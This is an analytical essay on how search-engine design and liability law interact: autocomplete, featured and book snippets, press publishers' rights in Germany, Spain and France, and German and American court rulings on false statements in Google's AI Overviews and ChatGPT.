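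Data protection law now gives people another way to get a result removed, so the obviousness test does not alone determine what Google must remove in Germany. In *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2022), the BGH considered a removal demand under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the 2018 judgment had not applied.

Authorship mattered less in these two German cases than it tends to under Section 230. After a complaint, Google had to act on unlawful suggestions, but on search results only if the violation was also obvious. That gives it some reason to prefer other people's words, but in both cases it could wait until someone objected. (A Munich court distinguished these older cases in 2026, when it ruled on Google's AI-written summaries.) The bigger difference is that in Germany a complaint creates the duty to act, while the Sixth Circuit treated Google's decision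 to ignore O'Kroley's complaint as a protected editorial choice.

### Fewer suggestions about people

Google (2016) said in a June blog post that it had changed the autocomplete algorithm "a while ago" so that it would not complete a person's name with offensive or disparaging terms. The same rules applied whoever the person was. Google said it had received feedback that autocomplete too often predicted offensive, hurtful or inappropriate queries about people, and it gave no legal reason for the change.

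Other changes also had public explanations that did not involve the law. In December 2016 Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil" after a newspaper drew attention to it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google removes 'are Jews evil' suggestion from autocomplete search results*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Method To Report Autocomplete Suggestions* reports that when Google tested a tool for reporting offensive suggestions, it talked about surfacing high-quality content and said autocomplete was not an exact science.

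I wouldn't take this as proof that the law had no influence. A company has little reason to announce that it is afraid of lawsuits, and by 2016 Google had been fighting them for years. Kayser-Bril (2020) recounts in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* that a Paris court found Google guilty of slander over a suggestion in 2009. Popyer (2016) notes that several foreign courts had made Google remove suggestions or modify its algorithm. The clearest link between a court order and a removal is in R.S.'s own case. He obtained a preliminary injunction in May 2010, and the BGH records that the suggestions no longer appeared after Google's German representative received it.

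Whatever its reasons, Google responded by showing fewer suggestions. It did not replace them with quotations or add links to sources, either of which would have been strange in a search box. A filter on disparaging words cannot distinguish a false accusation from a true one, so it may hide a useful query about a real fraud. The filter also did not catch everything. In 2020 Kayser-Bril tested search engines for the research group AlgorithmWatch and still found slanderous and false suggestions.

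### The seizure snippet

A quotation matters much more in one of Google's featured snippets than in an ordinary snippet. Google's software finds a paragraph relevant to a question, displays it at the top of the results and highlights the part that seems to answer the question. An ordinary snippet mainly helps a user decide whether to open a page, but a featured snippet is meant to be the answer, so the user has less reason to open the page. Copyright gives Google a reason to keep the passage short, which makes it easier to lose the context.

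In October 2021 a Twitter user posted the seizure result, which presented a list of things not to do as advice, and Henderson and colleagues verified it at the time. The meaning of such a list often depends on its heading. "Hold the person down" is a sensible warning under the words "Do not" but dangerous advice without them. If the software starts its extract just below the heading, it reverses the meaning of every instruction while copying the words exactly, so a word-by-word check against the page would find no error.

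Whether a snippet keeps its meaning also depends on how the page is written. *First Aid for Seizures*, from the US public health agency CDC, warns readers not to hold the person down or put anything in their mouth. Each warning begins with "Don't", so a sentence copied from the list would keep its meaning. But a search engine can't count on every author to write this way, and a purely extractive system can't add a missing "don't", because it can only copy words from the page.

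*O'Kroley* would not help Google much if someone followed the seizure advice and sued. The ellipsis in that case came from the source, whereas here Google's software left out the words that made the list safe. Murawski's case is closer, since Ask.com had also removed something that separated two pieces of text, and it favors immunity. Under the material contribution test, though, Henderson and colleagues' doubts about immunity for the seizure advice look justified, because the omission is what made the text harmful.

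### Whether immunity shaped the products

Autocomplete doesn't fit well with the idea that Section 230 determined how Google designed these products, since the company should then have quoted other people's words and avoided composing its own. Google offered autocomplete in the United States even though, as Popyer points out, no American court had decided whether a search engine could be liable for defamatory suggestions. Google may have expected to win such a case because the suggestions come from users' queries, but it also kept autocomplete in Germany after the BGH had called the suggestions Google's own content.

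Snippets also have a simpler explanation. When search engines adopted them, software could copy a sentence far more reliably than it could write one, so quotation was the obvious design regardless of the law. Immunity made it cheaper to run that design at an enormous scale, but I think it allowed the design rather than shaped it.

Immunity probably had more effect on what happened after a mistake. Google fixed the seizure snippet, which had attracted public attention, and Henderson and colleagues mention no lawsuit over it. O'Kroley's snippet embarrassed only him, and Google still hadn't removed it when he lost his appeal, although by then a search for his name brought up news of the lawsuit first.

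## Copyright limits on quotations in search results

Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, so a search engine that copies other people's words still has to keep the excerpts short. Two long disputes, one over scanned books and one over newspaper previews in Europe, show how short the excerpts have to be and what Google did when it had no permission to show more.

### Three lines at a time

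In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of large research libraries, without asking the authors, to build a search engine for books. By 2005 anyone could search the scanned books and see short passages containing the search term, and that year the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, and several authors sued. In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that both scanning the books and displaying the passages were fair use. By then Google had scanned more than 20 million books.

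Google's software divides an ordinary page into eight horizontal strips, each of which is one snippet, so a snippet from a 24-line page is three lines long. A search for a word in a particular book shows at most three snippets, no more than one from any page, and everyone who searches for that word sees the same ones. The strips have fixed positions and don't overlap, so a reader can't get the next few lines by searching for the last words of a snippet.

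A persistent reader can still collect more snippets by searching for other words. To limit this, Google permanently hides one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, which the court estimated to be about 22% of the text. It shows no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where three lines may be all a reader wants. Since 2005 it has also removed books from snippet view when the rights holder asks.

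The court first had to explain why Google needed to show any text, since it had already approved a similar library search tool that showed none. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, gave the example of a search that finds 39 uses of "Einstein" in a book. From the snippets, a reader can see whether the book discusses Einstein's theories or mentions the author's cat, which is called Einstein. The court counted this information about the book in Google's favor under the first fair use factor.

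Under the third and fourth factors, the court asked how much of a book people could read without paying for it. To test this, the plaintiffs' lawyers had researchers run searches on their clients' books over several weeks. The researchers never reached 16% of any book, and most of what they found was scattered fragments. The court thought that the labor needed to collect fragments would cost far more than the book, and that the fragments would be a poor substitute for it. It added that a coherent block of 16% would raise "a very different question".

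The scattering of the snippets therefore mattered more than the percentage of the book they showed. The court also counted it in Google's favor that the software cuts the text by lines, regardless of where sentences begin and end, because this makes an author's discussion hard to follow. That is a minor nuisance for someone deciding whether to get a book, but it would be a serious defect in a product that presented quotations as answers, as happened with the seizure snippet.

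The opinion gave Google much more freedom to use facts. Leval's example is a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. A snippet from a biography gives the year, 1921, and the student no longer needs the book. The court did not count the lost sale as a copyright harm, because copyright does not protect facts. It noted that Google could lawfully take the year from the biography and answer the student itself. But the judges also wrote in a footnote that people who check or rely on a factual work may need to quote it, "lest a change of expression unwittingly alter the facts".

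### Google's reasons for the limits

Google adopted these limits without a court order. LLRX's *The Google Library Project*, an early account, already describes the cap of three snippets and the exclusion of certain books. On the day the authors sued, Google vice president Wojcicki (2005) wrote in *Google Print and the Authors Guild* that Google did not show "even a single page" of a copyrighted book without permission, and she invoked fair use. In a 2006 leaflet, Google said it had "carefully structured" the product to comply with the Copyright Act.

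Google also showed far more whenever copyright allowed it. According to Google's *Brief for Appellee* (2014), readers could view and download out-of-copyright books in full, and publishers who joined a separate program generally let Google display about 20% of a book. In 2008 Google agreed to a settlement that would have let it offer complete electronic copies on certain conditions and pay the rights holders, but a judge rejected the deal in 2011 as unfair to the authors it would have bound. Google's willingness to make this deal suggests that it did not prefer three-line quotations for their own sake.

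Some limits have a clearer legal motive than others. The three-snippet cap, the fixed strips and the hidden pages don't help anyone find a book, and Google told the court that they were meant to stop people reading or copying any significant amount. It left out dictionaries and cookbooks because even a small snippet could replace the book. The size of a snippet was also meant to give readers enough context to judge the book's relevance. Google probably removed books on request as much because of its relations with publishers as because of the law, since fair use needs no permission.

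Google wrote the brief to win a copyright case, so it had an incentive to present its design as protection for authors. But the different treatment of licensed and out-of-copyright books is hard to explain any other way. The court also approved snippet view only "as presently designed", which gave Google a reason to keep the limits after it won.

### Germany and the free license

European newspaper publishers objected to much shorter quotations, the line or two of text beneath a headline in search results. On August 1, 2013, Germany gave publishers a new right to forbid search engines to use their articles, except for "individual words or tiny text fragments", according to the Bundeskartellamt (2015), the German competition authority. It was unclear how long a tiny fragment could be. An arbitration board put the limit at seven words in September 2015, according to Digiday's *'Abuse of market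 power'*, but leistungsschutzrecht.info (2019), a website critical of the law, reported that the meaning was still uncertain.

In the summer of 2014 VG Media, a collecting society for about 200 publishers, took Google to court. Google announced that it would show only headlines for those publishers unless they let it use their text and pictures for free. Three other German services, T-Online, web.de and GMX, stopped listing several of the publishers' newspapers, according to the AFP report *Google removes news snippets in Germany legal fight* (2014).

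Axel Springer, Germany's biggest news publisher, refused Google permission to quote from four of its websites, but gave up after two weeks. Springer said that clicks from Google's search results had fallen by 40% and clicks from Google News by 80%, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2014). Its chief executive said that the company would have shot itself "out of the market" if it had persisted.

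These figures come from Springer, which wanted to convince regulators that Google was too powerful, and they cover a very short period. They are still useful evidence about quotation. Google had kept the headlines and links, so the missing text and pictures probably account for most of the lost clicks.

German law required Google to get permission for longer excerpts, and publishers could charge for it, but Google used its bargaining power to get free licenses. A newspaper that refused would lose readers to rivals that agreed, while Google could do without any one newspaper's previews. The Bundeskartellamt declined to open proceedings, reasoning that competition law cannot force even a dominant company to risk substantial damages when the law is unclear. But it warned that removing a publisher's website from the results completely could be unlawful.

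In *Judgment in Case C-299/17* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that German courts must disregard the law because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft. The law had therefore been unenforceable all along, but the threat of damages had been enough to make Google cut its quotations.

Germany introduced a replacement right in 2021 under a new EU directive. Corint Media, a collecting society with a stake in the matter, complains in a statement on PresseBox that publishers grant Google such broad rights under its Showcase contracts that the new right is hard to enforce.

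### Spain and the fee nobody could waive

Spain's 2014 law ruled out the German outcome by making the publishers' right to a fee "inalienable", so a newspaper could not agree to appear in Google News for free. Google closed Google News in Spain in December 2014 but kept its ordinary search engine running there. The news service returned in June 2022, after Spain changed the law to let publishers negotiate individually.

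The closure let economists measure whether news excerpts help or hurt newspapers. An aggregator such as Google News may lead people to articles they would not have found, or its excerpts may tell them enough that they never click. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016) compared daily visits to Spanish news sites before and after the closure with visits to French and Italian sites, where Google News continued. For example, if visits fell by 12% in Spain and 2% in the other countries, this method would attribute about ten percentage points of the Spanish drop to the closure. The data covered 151 sites, 50 of them Spanish, according to Copyright Evidence's *Calzada and Gil (2016)*.

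The published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* estimates that Spanish newspapers lost between 8% and 14% of their daily visits after losing Google News. The service had evidently been bringing them more readers than it took away. The estimate assumes that Spanish sites would otherwise have followed the same trend as French and Italian ones. It also measures the effect of losing the entire service, including the links, so it can't isolate the effect of the quotations.

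The German part of the study found no significant effect on total visits for the publishers that refused permission, taken as a group, but visits to Springer's sites fell by about 8%. This is compatible with Springer's much larger figures, which counted only visitors arriving from Google. The study concluded that governments should let publishers and aggregators negotiate their own terms, according to the Smith School of Business' *A Google tax may be a bad idea after all*.

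### France and the order to negotiate

France adopted its law on July 24, 2019, three months after the EU directive that required it. The directive gives press publishers a right over the online use of their articles but exempts links and "very short extracts", again without setting a word limit. Google responded as it had in Germany. From October 2019, it would show text previews and pictures from French publishers only if they gave permission for free, and the vast majority did.

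This time the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, intervened. According to Blocman (2024), in *French competition authority fines Google EUR 250m for breaching obligations*, magazine publishers complained in November 2019, as did news agencies and other publishers. In April 2020 the authority ordered Google to negotiate payment in good faith and to keep displaying the publishers' content in the meantime. In July 2021 it fined Google €500 million for disobeying that order. Google then offered commitments, which the authority made binding in June 2022. In March 2024 the authority fined Google another €250 million for breaking some of them. This was its fourth decision in the case in four years, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights*.

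French publishers got negotiations when German publishers had given in, but the two countries' copyright rules were much alike and can't explain the difference. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Google and the French neighbouring rights saga* (2024) attributes it to competition law, since the competition authority treated Google's attempt to avoid the new right as a likely abuse of its dominant position. The authority's orders concerned how Google bargained and did not change the length limit for quotations.

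The 2024 fine also concerned Google's chatbot Bard. Google had used publishers' content for Bard without notifying them, and the Autorité found that it had given them no technical way to keep their articles out of Bard without affecting how they appeared in Google's other services. A newspaper that withheld its articles from Bard therefore risked losing its search previews too. Google agreed not to contest the facts.

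### Quoting less without generating

In the earlier worked example, a high enough copyright cost made generation more profitable than quotation. Google instead quoted less, a cheaper option that the example left out. It limited book snippets to three lines, reduced German previews to headlines and closed a news service in Spain. None of these copyright rules led Google to replace the missing quotations with its own summaries, although the Second Circuit had said that it could freely restate facts.

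Part of the explanation, as with the first search snippets, is that software could not yet write reliable summaries, which was still true for the day's news in 2019. A company under the same pressure today could have a language model rewrite the article.

Rewriting may not avoid the European right, however. Schebitz (2026) reports in *Presseverlegerrecht* that an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave an opinion in November 2026 on Google's chatbot Gemini and the press publishers' right. According to Schurter (2026), in *Urteil zu KI-Chatbots in Europa*, the Advocate General considers that Gemini and other chatbots can infringe the law. The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule. If the judges agree, a search company that replaces its excerpts with chatbot answers may still need the publishers' permission.

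## The German rulings on Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews feature places a summary written by a language model above many of its search results. It reached Germany in March 2025, according to Xpert.Digital. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, and parts of each summary link to web pages. In 2026, two German courts ruled within four days of each other on whether the law should treat these summaries as Google's own text. A Munich court thought that it should, while a Berlin court thought that users see the summaries only as a new way of displaying search results.

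### "Yes" to a question about a scam

The Munich case concerned Verlagshaus24, the name under which a local publishing house sells its publications online. When someone typed the name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". On January 20, 2026, that search produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. A search on January 26 produced a differently worded text with much the same message.

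LG München I (2026) lists the claims in the two overviews. According to the overviews, the publisher lured customers into subscriptions they did not know they were buying, kept demanding money after they had paid, and sent bills for things like a "Premium Gold" package after telephone calls that never took place. The overviews also connected the publisher and its subsidiary GeraMond with other companies, and advised readers on what to do if they had fallen for the alleged scam. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor GeraMond.

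The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2, by letter and by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On February 10 the search still returned a text with much the same content, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. At some point before the ruling, new versions of the overview included a warning not to confuse the business with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, so it isn't clear that the complaint contributed to it.

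The publishers relied on a sworn statement that they had no connection with the companies in the overviews. It came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). Google offered no specific evidence against it. On May 28 the court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims the publishers challenged, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers had asked only for an order to stop, so the court did not consider damages.

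The publishers lost on two points. One overview had said that they worked with a debt collection company. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. The other accusation appeared in neither overview. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would not forbid an opinion that readers form for themselves.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

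German law distinguishes between a person who violates someone's rights directly and a person who contributes to another's violation. The contributor usually has to act only after a complaint. Search engines normally count as contributors, and under the BGH's 2018 judgment they need to act only if the violation is obvious. That changes if a search engine adopts other people's content as its own. Judges decide whether it has done so from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user, and the BGH has told them to be cautious about finding that it has.

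Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The Munich court said that a results page shows links and snippets, whereas the overview presented an evaluation in its own words and structure. The overview answered the query with "Yes", listed the typical features of the alleged scam under a separate heading and ended with advice. None of the linked pages organized the material this way. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the software and alone could influence its algorithms.

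The court gave even more weight to the fact that the overview contained claims found on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or mentioned that the businesses kept changing their names. In the same way, an AI system could combine two harmless pages about Dana Whitlock into an accusation that neither page supports.

Whether Google is responsible for an accurate paraphrase depends on which of these two reasons is enough. If Google is responsible only for what its model adds, the paraphrase remains other people's content, which is roughly the position on Section 230 that Volokh and Miers came close to agreeing on. If new wording is enough, every overview is Google's own statement. A later passage in the judgment supports this stricter reading. Google had pointed out that customers on review sites made some of the same complaints. The court answered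 that Google had adopted those complaints by writing its own sentences based on them, which did not appear word for word in the reviews.

Google also relied on the BGH's judgments about search results and autocomplete. The BGH had limited the duties of search engines partly because nobody could find anything on the internet without them. The Munich court pointed out that search works with links alone, though many users may like the overviews. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence. Overviews also differ from autocomplete because they answer a question instead of suggesting one.

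The court also rejected Google's argument that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the linked pages. German courts had already rejected a similar argument from newspapers, whose headlines many people read without reading the article. If a headline makes a complete statement, the publisher is liable for it even if the article corrects it. The court applied the same rule to the overview, which made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. A prominent warning might improve Google's position a little, but the court said that liability for a statement does not generally disappear because readers could disprove it through further research.

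The judges also worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites had not made the accusation, so a court could not order them to withdraw it. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, an invented accusation that took some work to disprove would have stayed online. Volokh made nearly the same point about American law when he argued against immunity for ChatGPT.

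Part of the court's reasoning makes criticism riskier when a model generates it than when a person writes the same words, because the generated version gets weaker free-speech protection. The court classified the statement that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh and badly reasoned. But this opinion rested on the false connection with other companies. It also came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction, so the court regarded Google's interest in it as mainly commercial.

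### A duty to check the answer against its sources

A search engine's usual excuse for not investigating complaints is that it has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich court thought this excuse didn't apply to overviews, because Google has both the overview and the pages behind it and can compare them without contacting anybody. So once someone complains, Google has to make the comparison even if the violation isn't obvious.

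The court did not decide whether the duty begins only with a complaint. It said one might consider such a limit, but the publishers had complained twice and Google still had not made the comparison. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement the overview is.

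To make the comparison, a reviewer or a program would split the overview into claims and check whether the passage linked to each one supports it. In this case, even a simple search for the publishers' names should have been enough to reject the law firm's article as a source for accusations against them, because the article did not name them.

But a claim can pass this check and still be false. For statements of fact that damage a reputation, the court put the burden of proving the truth on Google. Reviews by unknown customers did not meet that burden, since review sites do not verify what people post, and Google had not shown that it or its software had examined the claims. Google therefore avoids liability for such a statement, even a grounded one, only if it can also show that the source is right.

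Correcting the text did not end the case. Google itself said the wording changes with the software, so the court could not rule out that the accusations would return. Under German law, Google could have removed that risk by signing a promise to pay a penalty for any repetition, but it had not.

### Perfume imitations in Berlin

On June 1, 2026, Berlin Regional Court II refused an injunction against Google over the same feature. The applicant belonged to a perfume and cosmetics group and objected to answers about "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins), perfumes that imitate well-known brands. When users asked for scent twins of one of its perfumes, AI Overviews listed companies that sold imitations and linked to their websites. AI Mode, a version of Google search that allows follow-up questions, did the same. For some searches, paid advertisements also appeared above the overview.

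The company argued that Google was infringing its trademarks. A trademark owner can object only if the other party uses the mark. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, that party must engage in active conduct, control the use, and use the mark in its own commercial communication. An online marketplace does not use a mark merely because its sellers do, and Google does not use one when it lets advertisers choose a brand name as a search keyword.

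In LG Berlin II (2026), the court held that Google did not use the perfume brands in its overviews, because an ordinary user would not think that a search company was selling the perfumes. They would recognize the overview as merely "a new search result format" that summarizes other people's pages, given its many links and its position above the ordinary results. The court also held that Google had no determining influence on the content, which depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the query.

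The claim under unfair competition law failed because Google, which runs a search engine, does not compete with a company that sells perfume. Google received no payment for the links in the overviews, and any help it gave the imitators was incidental.

### How far the two decisions conflict

The different claims explain most of the difference in outcome. Even if the Berlin court had regarded the overview as Google's own text, the perfume company would probably have lost, because a magazine that compares perfumes in its own words is not selling perfume and so does not compete with the manufacturer. The truth of the text was the central issue in Munich but was not at issue in Berlin. The Munich court also relied partly on Google's failure to check the text after two complaints, whereas the perfume company had expressly said that its case was not about a failure to act after a complaint.

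The two courts' reasons are harder to reconcile. Both asked whether an ordinary user would think Google had adopted the content as its own. The Berlin court thought the links made it clear that the content came from others, even if the AI did not expressly refer to the source text. For the Munich court, the links made no difference. The courts also disagreed about control, with Munich emphasizing that only Google can influence the algorithms and Berlin that other people write the pages. Both points are accurate, but the Berlin court's point does not fit the Munich case, because the worst accusations there did not appear on any of the pages.

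SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), another law firm's commentary, tries to reconcile the decisions by suggesting that a provider is more likely to be responsible the further an answer departs from its sources and the more it evaluates them. This explains both results well and would reward faithful summaries, but it fits less well with what the Munich court said about paraphrased customer reviews. Grünecker thinks the courts took different approaches and prefers Berlin's, warning that holding companies responsible for every generated answer could encourage them to suppress too much.

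### The appeal and the other German cases

Both decisions come from trial courts in preliminary proceedings, and neither court has to follow the other. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). It also said that the vast majority of its overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but at Google's scale it would still leave a great many false ones.

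The BGH may reach the question through another case. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), the appeals court in Hamm based a similar responsibility on unfair competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the BGH. A Hamburg court had already applied personality rights to a statement that a chatbot had made up in September 2025. In the same month, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but, PPC Land reports, dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. Vetrugno overstates how far these rulings converge on the same result, since he does not discuss the Berlin decision and the Frankfurt claimant lost.

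The only product change in the court record is the new wording of the overviews about Verlagshaus24. Neither judgment describes a change to AI Overviews as a whole, so the rulings are better evidence of Google's new incentives than of how it has responded to them.

### What the Munich rule rewards

Suppose a blog falsely states that Dana Whitlock stole trade secrets. If Google shows that sentence as a snippet, the 2018 rule lets Google leave it up after Whitlock complains unless the falsehood is obvious, which it usually won't be. If an overview repeats the accusation in new words, the Munich rule requires Google to look into her complaint, and in court Google would have to show that the accusation is true. The snippet carries less legal risk, although the reader learns the same false thing from it. This gives Google a reason to quote rather than generate, which is close to the incentive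 that Henderson and colleagues predicted for the United States. Here it comes from a court that was trying to protect the person defamed. European press publishers' rights limit how much a snippet can copy from a newspaper, but they are unlikely to stop Google from quoting one sentence from a blog.

Quoting has an advantage only when the source is wrong or Google cannot prove it is right. An accurate summary of a true report is lawful in Germany whoever wrote it. Google also has a business reason to keep the overviews, so it may look for a response that costs less than going back to snippets everywhere.

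Google could respond by checking each overview before displaying it, by waiting for complaints and handling them well, or by showing no overview when a query combines a name with a word like "scam". An example with made-up numbers shows how these options differ. Suppose Google displays a million overviews about the reputations of people and companies, and 10,000 of them contain a damaging falsehood. The model invented the falsehood in 6,000 of these and repeated it from a web page in the other 4,000. Checking overviews against their sources catches 90% of the inventions but none of the repeated falsehoods, and it blocks 5% of the sound overviews. Fifty of the people harmed complain.

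| Google's response | False overviews left | Sound overviews lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remove those that people complain about | 9,950 | 0 |
| Check against sources before display | 4,600 | 49,500 |
| Show no overview for these queries | 0 | 990,000 |

If the duty begins with a complaint, Google can meet it by dealing with 50 overviews and has little legal reason to build the check. If Google is responsible from the moment of display, it has much more reason to build the check, but 4,600 false overviews would remain, so a cautious company might prefer to show no overviews. The question that the Munich court left open therefore has a large effect on whether the ruling makes overviews more accurate or leads Google to remove them.

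Handling complaints is also harder than the table suggests. The Berlin court noted that the software writes a new text for every query, so the same query may produce different answers. To compare an answer with its sources later, a company would have to save each answer together with the pages behind it. It would also need to stop the same accusation from returning in different words, which a filter for the old sentence would not do. Grünecker advises companies to build ways of tracing answers to their sources, investigating complaints, and correcting or suppressing errors. Good records of this kind would also help outside reviewers.

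When Google stopped autocompleting people's names with disparaging words, it also hid warnings about real scammers. Showing no overview has the same disadvantage. Even in the Munich case, Google could have truthfully reported that customers had complained on review sites about poor service and about subscriptions they had paid for and not received. An overview limited to that fact would have been far more accurate than the one Google displayed, although the ruling doesn't make clear whether it would have been legally safe.

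The ruling costs Google little directly. It covers two publishers, awards no damages and requires Google to pay 80% of the court costs. Its influence on design will depend on how many other people complain and whether higher courts agree.

### The new Product Liability Directive

From December 9, 2026, EU countries must apply new rules on defective products, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

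The directive would not have helped the Munich publishers. Only natural persons can claim under it, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, so Whitlock could not use it to recover for a lost job.

Liability is less clear when someone follows a wrong answer and gets hurt. The directive's introductory text states that information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not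 make the newspaper a defective product.

A search company could compare its overview to that newspaper column. A patient who followed dangerous seizure advice could answer that the company supplied software, which is a product, and that the software malfunctioned when it dropped the words "do not". The directive does not settle which argument is right. If courts accept the patient's, quoting would give the company little protection, because software can omit a warning when copying a page as well as when summarizing it.

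## American defamation suits over chatbot answers

The Munich publishers won an order against Google without proving that anyone at the company had been careless. An American plaintiff has to prove fault and usually some harm, so an AI company can lose the protection of Section 230 and still face little risk from a defamation suit. OpenAI won one of the first suits over a chatbot's answer outright in 2025. Three later suits, all against Google, have gone better for the plaintiffs so far, although none has reached trial.

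### How OpenAI won *Walters*

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a court complaint by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the foundation was accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the case. According to Walters, as reported in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, Riehl then asked for the complaint itself and received an entirely invented text with the wrong case number. A system that could only quote existing documents could not have produced that text.

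Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the judge had three independent reasons: what the answer meant to its reader, fault and damages.

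The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before and had accepted a notice that its output might be incorrect. He had also seen several other warnings and a message that ChatGPT couldn't provide what he wanted. He admitted that he hadn't believed the accusation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

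The passage of the ruling quoted in Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) is about a reader in the journalist's position. Someone who saw a single answer and no warnings might be in a very different position, so Quinn Emanuel reads this part of the ruling too broadly when it treats it as a finding that no reasonable person could have taken ChatGPT's output for fact.

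Walters also failed to prove fault. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn say they showed that the company had not even been negligent, because it led the industry in reducing invented answers and took great care to warn users. This standard is forgiving if every company's models produce invented answers, because a developer then only has to keep pace with its competitors. To show actual malice, Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that some of its answers were invented. The judge wanted evidence that somebody at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false, and Walters had none. He couldn't recover damages either. It is hard to see what harm the accusation had done, since the reader at the center of the case hadn't believed it.

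The judge did not base her decision on Section 230. Gibson Dunn says that she adopted all of its arguments, which implies that OpenAI did not ask for immunity at this stage. An outside brief had raised the issue, warning the court against granting immunity.

OpenAI took almost two years to win without immunity. It filed three motions to dismiss before it asked for summary judgment, according to Walters's brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025). It then needed evidence about its warnings, including an expert's testimony, to win.

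### Links that don't support the answer

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has the kind of evidence Walters lacked. In late 2024, its sales representatives noticed that customers were canceling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had learned from Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued it.

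The company sued Google in March 2025. Its complaint alleges that an AI Overview cited numerous sources for the accusation, none of which contained it. One customer allegedly gave up a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed, even after Wolf River's chief executive told the customer it was false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because the plaintiff seems to be a private company with measurable losses. If so, Wolf River would have to prove only negligence. It first put its losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million, but no court has tested either figure.

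The only reported ruling is about procedure. Google had 30 days to move the case to federal court after learning how much money was at stake. It took 87, so a federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026. The ruling did not address Section 230, and it isn't clear whether Google will invoke that law. No decision on the defamation claim itself has been reported since.

A federal court in Chicago has gone further in a similar case. James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and later helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. His memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. In May 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" allegedly saw AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The software had apparently confused him with Hall. Each overview linked to a Wikipedia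 page that did not contain the false statements.

Google argued that its overviews carry a warning, so ordinary users would not believe they convey facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). It also argued that anyone could check the linked page. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin rejected both arguments at an early stage of the case and let Keene's suit proceed over three of the four overviews he had challenged. The judge left the dispute over the warning for later because it wasn't in the complaint and Keene said that his lawyer's test searches had not displayed one.

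The judge's answer about the links matters more for product design. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes his view that a citation makes a factual statement look like a summary of something verifiable, so the reader sees no need to investigate further. He distinguished *Walters* because people who search for a man's net worth want facts, whereas Riehl had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a document for him. Like the Munich court, he gave little weight to Google's citing a source that didn't support the claim. A company that adds links in response to defamation law, without checking that they support the text, could make its position worse.

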